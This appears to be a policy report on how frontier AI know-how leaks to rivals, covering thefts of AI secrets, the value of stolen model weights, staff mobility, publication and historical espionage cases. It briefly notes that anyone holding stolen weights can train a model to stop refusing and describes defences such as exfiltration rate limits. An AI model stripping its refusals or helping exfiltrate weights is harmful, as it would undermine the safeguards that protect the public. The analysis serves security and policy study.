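### Three known thefts

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Toner, who was on its board at the time, lists the case as a theft of algorithmic secrets. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they told staff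 and the board but not the public or the FBI. Nobody has publicly linked the stolen material to a rival's model.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential documents, starting in 2022 while a young Chinese technology firm was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the files covered the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Some were blueprints for chips meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

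A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven counts for lack of evidence. The trade secret convictions stand, although Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret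 theft*.

No one has publicly identified a chip or a model that a Chinese company built from these files. In American courts, the recommended sentence for theft rises steeply with the size of the loss. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the guidelines recommended six months at most in this case, which suggests that the damage was hard to prove. A slower race between models would probably not have prevented the theft, because Google had been designing its own AI chips since the mid-2010s and would have had blueprints to steal anyway.

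Mercor, a $10 billion company, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models, and the code harvested login credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the attack had affected it. A second group, Lapsus$, then said it had as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.

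Toner told senators that much of this data could probably be used to train advanced models. That may be true, but the four-terabyte figure comes from the hackers. The samples they published appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much of the leak was annotated training data and how much was information about the experts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The three companies had good reason to worry even if no finished data got out, because a developer's instructions to a supplier reveal which skills it is working on and what it counts as a good answer.

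The hackers allegedly wanted $1 million for a copy of what may have been months of work, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays its contractors each day. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to go after the data but gives no evidence that any of them has it. The offer was nonexclusive, so several companies could have bought the same files, including American ones that trail the leaders, though the American companies would run a greater legal risk. This kind of leak depends on the race, because developers buy more expert data as their training runs grow, which leaves more of it with suppliers that may be easier to break into than the developers.

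### What a thief would gain from the weights

No developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by December 2026. Weaker models have leaked, though. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online, and within days enthusiasts were running the model on laptops. The lack of a confirmed theft at the frontier is only mildly reassuring, because victims may never notice that a file was copied, or may not disclose it. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year.

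A thief who takes a model's weights gets the product of the leader's compute as well as its know-how. Suppose the thief instead takes only a method that doubles training efficiency, which is a larger gain than most of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested gave. At the rates estimated earlier, a doubling equals two to three months of progress. The follower still has to spend months training a model on its own chips to get that benefit.

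Stealing a model's weights would let a rival catch up to that model at once. For a Chinese company, that would typically mean gaining four to seven months of progress, or more if the leader had not yet released the model. The thief would also get skills that the leader withholds from its customers, such as writing exploits, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

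The benefit of a theft would fade unless the follower stole again. In the earlier example where the gap settled at 7.5 points, Gan's equation implies that even if a theft closed the gap completely, it would be back to roughly 3.8 points in seven months and 5.2 in a year. This estimate leaves out what the follower does with the stolen model in the meantime. A model that can do much of the work of AI research would speed up the follower's own research, though China, with much less compute, could run far fewer copies of it.

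Racing has an obvious drawback for a leader worried about theft of its model weights. A rival that steals them gets everything the leader has built up to that day, including the progress the leader rushed to make.

### How well companies could resist a state

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organization RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and steal its weights. They defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

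| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the very best of those agencies |

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Much of their nearer-term advice was ordinary good practice, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. According to Toner, the study identified many improvements that companies could make immediately.

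Anthropic's account of its own security a year later, in May 2025, was consistent with this. The company introduced stricter protections that aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not promise to stop a state program that specifically targeted it, which is the attacker that matters most in a race against China.

One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because model weights are such large files, this gives defenders time to notice a theft. Copying five terabytes takes 14 hours at 100 megabytes a second but 58 days at one megabyte a second. Without such a limit, the size of the weights doesn't protect them. Lapsus$ claims to have taken roughly as much data from Mercor as a leading model's weights would fill. Bandwidth limits also can't stop people who leave a company from taking ideas with them.

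### Researchers who change employers

Toner notes that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets in their heads to new employers and other countries, which is easy when a secret is only a sentence long. In early 2024, "reward only the final answer and let the model reason for as long as it likes" would have been a valuable secret. The idea is easy to think of, but so are many alternatives, and a company may have to use a great deal of compute to find out which one works in a large model. A researcher who has seen which ideas worked and which failed can save a new employer much of that compute.

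Companies can do little to prevent this. Google could show a jury the files that Ding had copied, but there is no similar evidence when employees carry what they know in their heads. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

People change jobs more easily within a city than between countries, so an American rival should gain more from staff moves than a Chinese one. Epoch AI similarly says that knowledge spreads among companies in the same region, which probably helps developers in the San Francisco Bay Area most.

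Even so, a rival can hire many people who know the leaders' methods and still not reach the frontier. In 2025 Meta recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other AI companies, reportedly offering some more than $100 million, and it had plenty of chips. More than a year later, its Muse Wonder model still trailed Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. This is only one company, though, and bad management could explain the result as well as anything else.

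DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a mostly home-grown staff. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek therefore did not depend on recruiting from American companies. But a single recruit could pass on a secret that fits in one sentence, and career histories cannot show whether anyone did.

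Some of the know-how that Chinese founders and researchers brought home also has little to do with the present race. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with Google researchers on improvements to the Transformer that they published in 2019. A slowdown by American companies now would not affect what he had already learned.

Researchers who moved more recently could bring newer secrets. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Such researchers know things their former employers have not published, whether or not they use them. The pace of the race does matter here, since a researcher who leaves a faster company has seen more.

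However, the flow toward the United States is larger. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. Epoch AI notes that people also move from developers with little compute to those with a lot, especially from universities to companies. On balance, migration probably helps the leader, and the race may even strengthen this effect, because the money that companies raise to compete pays for the salaries and chips that attract researchers.

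Once know-how has reached China, job changes spread it further. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that produce competitive models. Xiaomi, better known for phones and household appliances, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo team, previously worked at DeepSeek. A model can be popular because it is cheap, so Xiaomi's share is weak evidence of how close it is to the frontier. But to enter the field so quickly, Xiaomi must have found much of the necessary knowledge already circulating.

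### Advances that their inventors published

Eight Google researchers published the most important advance, the Transformer, in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Google released a comparable chatbot. By then most of the eight had left Google, one of them for OpenAI.

Here the follower passed the leader, which copying alone cannot achieve in Gan's model. OpenAI's own contribution was to train ever larger Transformers on ever more text. Google had the same design and more chips, and could have done the same. Google also gained from publishing, because it could use the improvements that researchers elsewhere made to the Transformer. The paper did not come out of a race with China, since publishing was normal for industrial AI laboratories in 2017.

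A rival can build a close imitation from much less than a full paper. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure system, but described it only in outline. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew that the system used attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, and that it went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure. They did not know the exact design, what the training rewarded or which tricks made it work. Academics still built RoseTTAFold, the imitation mentioned earlier, and trained it in four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips.

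DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021, the same day that the academics published theirs. In 2022 another group, which included researchers from Columbia University, used that description to train a copy called OpenFold from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. The outline had been enough for outsiders to achieve most of the result within seven months, and the details let them reproduce the rest. DeepMind withheld the code when it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, but this gained it little time, because the start-up Chai Discovery had released a model of similar accuracy by September. All these systems are tiny compared with language models, so even a university can afford to repeat the training run.

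OpenAI revealed even less about o1, but other developers soon had reasoning models too. The table lists some of the earliest and how long each came after o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024.

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
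| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |

The Chinese companies were at least as quick as the American ones, despite having fewer chips and being farther from San Francisco gossip. Everyone learned the same thing from o1 at the same time, so it helped OpenAI's American competitors as much as its Chinese ones. These dates probably overstate how long copying the idea took, because companies decide when to release a model for many reasons. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet turning a working method into a product.

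Of these examples, o1 depended most on the leader's pace. If OpenAI had kept it internal for another six months, rivals would have had to discover the approach themselves, hire someone who knew it, or steal it. Some were probably already close to discovering it.

### What the leaders still publish

The leading companies no longer publish the equivalent of the Transformer paper. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Leading developers still publish test results and safety research, from which a follower can learn what a model can do but not how to build it.

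Chinese models have nevertheless stayed roughly as close to the frontier as they were in 2023. So followers either needed the leaders' papers less than one might think or found other sources, of which there were many. Meta released the weights of its Llama models along with detailed papers, and DeepSeek's first language model largely followed Llama's design. Universities and Chinese companies also kept publishing. If the leaders' silence slowed followers at all, distillation or better research of their own may have made up for it.

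Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. It cites an economic study which found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That is a substantial gain for a firm that spent nothing extra, but it is small compared with what a tenfold increase in compute does for a model. Epoch AI concedes that the comparison is loose, because market value and capability are different things.

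### What American companies take from Chinese ones

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are now building products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Such companies avoid the cost of pre-training by starting from a free model.

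None of these American companies is at the frontier. The companies at the frontier have little use for weights weaker than their own, but they can still use the methods. DeepSeek described latent attention, GRPO and its training with 8-bit numbers in enough detail for any competent team to apply them. Epoch AI adds that developers with open models are the easiest to copy. Outsiders don't know how much the leading companies have copied, because those companies no longer describe how they build their models.

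Leaders may now gain more from published methods than followers do. They can read their followers' papers in full, while followers have to work from hints. Leaders can also test an idea on more chips, and any method that saves more in larger models is worth more to them than to the company that invented it. Gan's equation leaves this out because it includes only leakage from leader to follower. A leader that absorbs a follower's methods also moves faster, and some of the resulting progress then leaks back to followers.

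Research flows back to the leaders only as long as followers choose to publish it. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. A Chinese company that reached the frontier would have the same reasons for secrecy that OpenAI had in 2023.

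## How fast earlier technologies reached rivals

Companies and governments copied one another's technology long before AI. Economists and historians have estimated how much copying saved the copiers, in cases that include drugs, machinery, computers, atomic bombs and fighter aircraft.

### What imitation cost companies

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the best-known measurement in 1981. They studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and found that a rival would need, on average, about 65% as much money and 70% as much time as the innovator to bring out a similar product. The costs include building factories and starting production as well as research, and an imitator has to pay for a factory however much it knows.

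Imitation costs varied widely around the average. In about half of the cases, they were below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's costs. In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, which Mansfield attributed to know-how the innovator had built up on related products. Patents did little to keep rivals out, and competitors imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

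Rivals usually learned of a company's work well before they could match it. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

It takes longer for a company to build on what it learns. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay by the age of the work that companies cite. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Both lags are far longer than the few months it took several companies to follow o1.

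### What managers relied on to protect an advance

Two large surveys asked research managers how companies protect the returns from an innovation. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues reported the Yale survey in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). In it, 650 managers in 130 lines of business rated each form of protection from 1 to 7. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published the Carnegie Mellon survey in 2000. It covered 1,478 American industrial laboratories and asked what percentage of their innovations each form of protection had worked for.

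| Protection | Yale, products | Yale, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

In both surveys, managers trusted lead time more than patents. A company that expects rivals to copy its product can still profit by selling it first and having the next one ready when the copies arrive. In the Yale survey, managers in most industries thought a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major innovation. The survey answers are opinions rather than measured profits, and Levin and colleagues warn that such rating scales introduce considerable error.

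### Why a follower needs its own research

The Yale managers also rated the ways of learning about a rival's technology, and they put independent research first, ahead of licensing and taking products apart. Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in 1989. They argued that a firm needs "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognize, understand and use knowledge from outside, and that it acquires this mostly by doing research itself. In their model, the knowledge a firm gains is

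M + γ(θR + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the fraction of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. Absorptive capacity, γ, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with M. A firm that does no research learns nothing even if its rivals publish everything.

Gan's model treats the follower's own research and the leakage rate as separate numbers. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the leakage rate depends partly on the research. In the earlier example, the leader advances 1 point a month, the follower's own research adds 0.25, and the leakage rate is 0.1, so the lag is 7.5 months. Halving the follower's own research raises the lag to 8.75 months. If the weaker research program also reduces the leakage rate to 0.07, an illustrative figure, the lag becomes 12.5 months. A shortage of chips could therefore slow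 a follower's own discoveries and also make it worse at copying.

### What spying did for East Germany

Governments rarely give economists access to records of what their spies stole. Such records are available for East Germany because a database kept by the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, its secret police, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It records nearly 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, with dates and keywords.

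Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to match this information to industries. They checked whether East Germany narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany more in industries that had recently received more stolen information. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. They estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return on the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

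The Stasi may have targeted industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) addressed this by using only the information expected from informants already in place in 1970, and the estimated effect was slightly larger. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no similar effect overall.

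The 2017 version also simulates East German productivity without spying. Converted into percentages of the West German level, its results are:

| | 1972 | 1989, actual | 1989, without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries studied | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Computers and electronics | 21% | 19% | 15% |

By this estimate, spying raised East Germany's relative productivity by about 6%, less than half the published figure. A one standard deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by similar amounts in the two versions, 6.9 percentage points in the first and, according to ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, 7.3 in the second. The estimated total therefore depends quite heavily on how one simulates a history without spying.

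About two thirds of the information that the researchers could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics, but East Germany still fell further behind in that field because Western companies were advancing too quickly. The same happens in Gan's model when the leader races.

Stolen information also replaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more of it later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 simulation, if East Germany had not spied, its extra research would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. So a country that steals technology would lose less without it than the technology contributes. Meyersson, quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

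The benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, and small and statistically uncertain where it was furthest behind. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity and suggests that a developer a few months behind the AI frontier could make good use of stolen secrets.

Most of the productivity gain came from a small number of items. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the information they assessed as "very valuable". This concentration may help explain why the historian Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, is much less impressed by the Stasi. He describes the agency wasting considerable time and resources in the case of one of its most capable spies, but a program can waste most of its effort and still be worthwhile because of a few good finds.

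BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany's planned economy and the broad Western trade embargo it faced might limit what the case implies for today. More recent thefts from American companies show a different pattern. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly disclosed incidents, 80% of which were meant to benefit China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40%, while failed attempts had no such effect. Yet Chinese exports in the targeted industries showed no net gain over ten years.

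American exports in those industries fell by 60%, a surprisingly large drop for individual thefts, so other causes probably contributed. The results for the companies are more convincing because the failed attempts provide a comparison. They suggest that a leader can lose much more from a theft than the thief gains. The victims also cut their research, which suggests that leakage doesn't always make leaders race harder.

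### What spies saved the Soviet bomb program

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American program. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not American disinformation.

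The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. By these estimates, spying shortened the time from Hiroshima to the first Soviet bomb by roughly a quarter to two fifths. The estimates leave out what the Soviets learned openly. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and within a week the American government published the Smyth Report, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of problems to solve.

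Spies could not supply the Soviets with uranium ore, reactors or the factories to extract plutonium. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore, and building an enriched-uranium bomb from the Soviets' poor ore would have been slow and expensive. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to turn plutonium into a bomb, so the information partly made up for the shortage of material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes from this that controls on chips and information might strengthen each other. For example, a stolen method that halved the compute needed for training would be worth as much to a follower as doubling its supply of chips.

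A stolen American design helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner, but the country also had excellent physicists and did not depend on further theft to improve the bomb. In 1951 it tested its own design, which was lighter than the first bomb and about twice as powerful.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past century. It compares Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the 1906 British battleship that made earlier battleships obsolete, with China's response to the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

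Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. German shipbuilders could draw on existing industries, including Krupp's steelmaking and a strong chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

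China had far more help in developing its J-20 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers got into Pentagon servers holding about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. It also obtained parts of a crashed stealth aircraft and had access to Russian, Israeli and European technology. But the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior in stealth, engines and probably electronics. They estimated that each J-20 cost 14% to 20% less than an F-22, although the prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16% to 30%.

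They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-22 has 1.7 million lines of software, and more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter. A single defector knows only a fraction of such a project. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Even the United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

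Building a complex design also requires specialized factories. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on making the quiet propellers used on American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Two cases cannot establish a trend, and the imitators differed as much as the weapons did. Germany before 1914 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China started its stealth program in the 1990s having built only old Soviet aircraft designs. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) debates the argument in the same journal. China was slow to copy stealth aircraft, but it has since built more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s and has fitted them with Chinese engines.

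### Which of these AI resembles

Chinese AI models trail by about four to seven months on average, a much shorter delay than in any of these cases, but AI advances also become outdated sooner. East Germany obtained a great deal of Western computer and electronics technology and still fell further behind in those fields, because the technology kept improving. These cases are therefore more useful for judging what makes copying easy or hard than for predicting how many months it will take.

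| Technology | How much is written down | Does the finished product reveal the method? | Industrial base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial products | Varies | Often, to a buyer who takes it apart | Rivals in the industry usually have one |
| East German computers | Designs and manufacturing documents | Partly | Advanced chip factories |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most of the design | No product for sale | Uranium mines, reactors, plutonium plants |
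| Stealth fighters | Blueprints, but not the builders' skills | Only if one crashes or changes hands | Highly specialized factories |
| AI models | The model, its code and its data | Little of the method, but the outputs are training material | Large numbers of AI chips |

AI is easier to copy than a bomb or a fighter because so much of it, including model weights, training code and data, exists as files. China did not get a working F-22 from fifty terabytes of aircraft data, but a thief with a few terabytes of weights would have a working model. Some of the most valuable know-how is tacit, however. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research "taste", the judgment about which problems are worth working on, which students acquire by working with experienced researchers. A thief who had a leader's current model but lacked that judgment would find it harder to produce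 the next one. The ease of copying files therefore helps a follower catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader.

Leaders benefit from selling access to a model rather than the model itself. In the Yale survey, managers considered secrecy more effective for processes than for products, presumably because a process can stay inside the factory while anyone can buy a product. A closed AI model is like a process, since customers never receive its weights or training recipe. But rivals can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, whereas using an ordinary product rarely helps anyone make it. None of the historical cases has a real equivalent, so they probably understate how much a follower can learn from a product on sale.

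The need for a large industrial base favors the leader. A follower in AI needs compute, which, like the scarce physical input the Soviet bomb program needed, it cannot simply copy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if the "scaling hypothesis" is true, meaning that present methods would lead to transformative AI if models were made large enough. The follower would then already know the main idea and lack only the hardware.

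AI chips are also much less specialized than the factories that make stealth fighters. The same chips can train almost any model, and companies can rent them, so a follower does not need a new kind of factory for each advance. In this respect, AI is more like the battleships, which Germany could build by redirecting industries it already had. That helps explain how DeepSeek could reproduce o1's reasoning in mathematics so quickly with chips it already owned. If a frontier model requires millions of chips, which CSIS considers possible by 2030, followers without them will be more like the Soviet Union before it found enough uranium.

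## Arguments for and against racing when a lead leaks

People who want the United States to race seldom deny that its advances leak to China. Some argue that governments can stop the leaks, and others that even a short lead will be enough once AI does the research. Still others argue that China would build the same systems without American help. Critics answer that a race for a decisive lead defeats its own purpose.

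### Stopping the leaks

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper urging democracies to lead in AI, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States and its allies keep restricted chips away from Chinese developers and stop them from distilling American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has no equivalent of a 2028 model until 2029 or 2030. In the second, they do neither, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains an advantage by adopting them faster.

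The argument assumes that Chinese labs have the talent to keep up but not the compute, and that they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, distilling American models and using those models as assistants in their own AI research. If governments closed these routes, the leader would keep more of the advantage it pays for, and racing would look better. But this is a case for slowing the follower, and it would hold just as well if American labs went no faster.

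Anthropic gives no derivation for its range. Most of its evidence concerns compute. It expects Huawei's output to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, and cites a study which estimates that with tighter restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The growth rates estimated earlier offer a rough way to turn this into months. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14- to 45-fold a year, a follower with equal know-how and an eleventh of the compute would trail by 8 to 11 months. A longer lead needs an advantage in know-how as well:

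| Lead | Gap in effective compute | Left for know-how to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14- to 45-fold | 1.3- to 4-fold |
| 24 months | 200- to 2,000-fold | 18- to 180-fold |

The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore believable, and a successful campaign against distillation might supply the missing factor. To reach the upper end, American labs would have to get at least 18 times as much out of each unit of compute as Chinese labs do. Mertens and colleagues put Google and Alibaba's Qwen team about level, and nothing in their estimates suggests an advantage of that size.

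A 24-month lead by the end of 2028 would also require Chinese progress to slow sharply. Suppose Chinese models were five months behind when Anthropic published the paper. To fall 24 months behind, they would have to make only 12 months of American progress in the following 31 months. To fall 12 months behind, they would have to make 24 months of American progress in that time, which is a much milder slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023.

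Tighter limits on chips may also push Chinese developers toward distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. AsiaOne reports that Chinese organizations are finding more sophisticated ways to do this with American models as the country tries to offset the limits. Anthropic instead expects limits on chips and on distillation to reinforce each other, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how severe the chip shortage becomes.

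Governments have been slow to act on leaks they knew about. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rule until November. The forecast of a 12-month lead therefore depends on enforcement that nobody has yet managed.

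Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would weaken its Chinese competitors, protect the value of its models and perhaps leave more chips for American buyers. But it also gives up revenue by refusing to sell in China, so its concern about authoritarian governments may well be sincere. Neither motive makes the 24-month figure more or less likely, but the range deserves less weight because Anthropic doesn't show how it was derived and would benefit if governments believed it.

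### Letting AI widen a short lead

A lead of a few months might be enough if AI takes over AI research. The leader's best model would help build a better one, which would build the next even faster, while the follower worked with weaker models. Anthropic expects the leader's larger supply of chips to strengthen this cycle.

Gan's 18-month scenario of accelerating research illustrates how much a short lead could matter. Its equations imply that when the leader's AI surpassed human scientists in every field, a rival following the same path six months behind would be only 29% of the way along the capability scale, and a rival two months behind would be 60% of the way. With the same compute, the leader's research would then be about five times as productive as that of the rival six months behind and two and a half times as productive as that of the rival two months behind.

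These figures assume that the rival has only its own models. A rival that could use the leader's latest model would have the same assistant as the leader, without having paid for the models in between. Suppose each generation costs $10 billion in research and the leader has built three. Building the fourth would bring the leader's total to $40 billion. A rival with access to the third could start on the fourth at once and spend only $10 billion, though it would still need enough chips and a team able to train a frontier model.

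Access of this kind would not put the rival ahead, because the leader can use the same model and usually gets it first. But the two would then be competing to build the fourth model faster from the same starting point. Gan's equation also handles this kind of leakage badly, because it has copying fade to nothing as the gap closes. The leader's model, used as a research assistant, would remain just as useful to the follower when the two sides are level, and could help it overtake the leader.

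Companies' terms of service do little to prevent this. Chinese labs already use American models in this way, according to Anthropic, which does not sell to them. Such use may be harder to spot than distillation, since a researcher who asks a model to debug a training program looks much like any other programmer.

Researchers and AI developers disagree about how soon AI-run research will matter. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more cautious that month in an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. He thought the most striking published evidence was OpenAI's figures showing that its researchers' spending on its own coding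 system was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they found the system valuable, but not as strong evidence of an explosion within six months. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing newer assessments that pointed to faster progress.

An essay from Australia's Lowy Institute expresses doubt that self-improvement will give either country an insurmountable advantage, because China is behind "but not by years". That argument is weaker if progress becomes as fast as in Gan's scenario, since even a lead of months could then be large. The length of the lead matters less than whether the follower stays cut off from the leader's models during those months.

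### Keeping the best models inside

The usual answer is that leaders won't sell their best models to rivals. A company could use them only for its own research and sell weaker ones, or sell narrow systems and finished products, such as drug designs or software. It could also limit each customer's queries, since AI research takes a great many. Companies already do some of this, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

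Withholding the newest model would stop rivals from distilling it or using it for research, though not from stealing it. As *America First* points out, withholding need not slow the leader's own research. It is therefore an attractive way to keep a lead, but a poor substitute for slowing down if the aim is safety, because the most dangerous systems would arrive just as soon and fewer outsiders could examine them.

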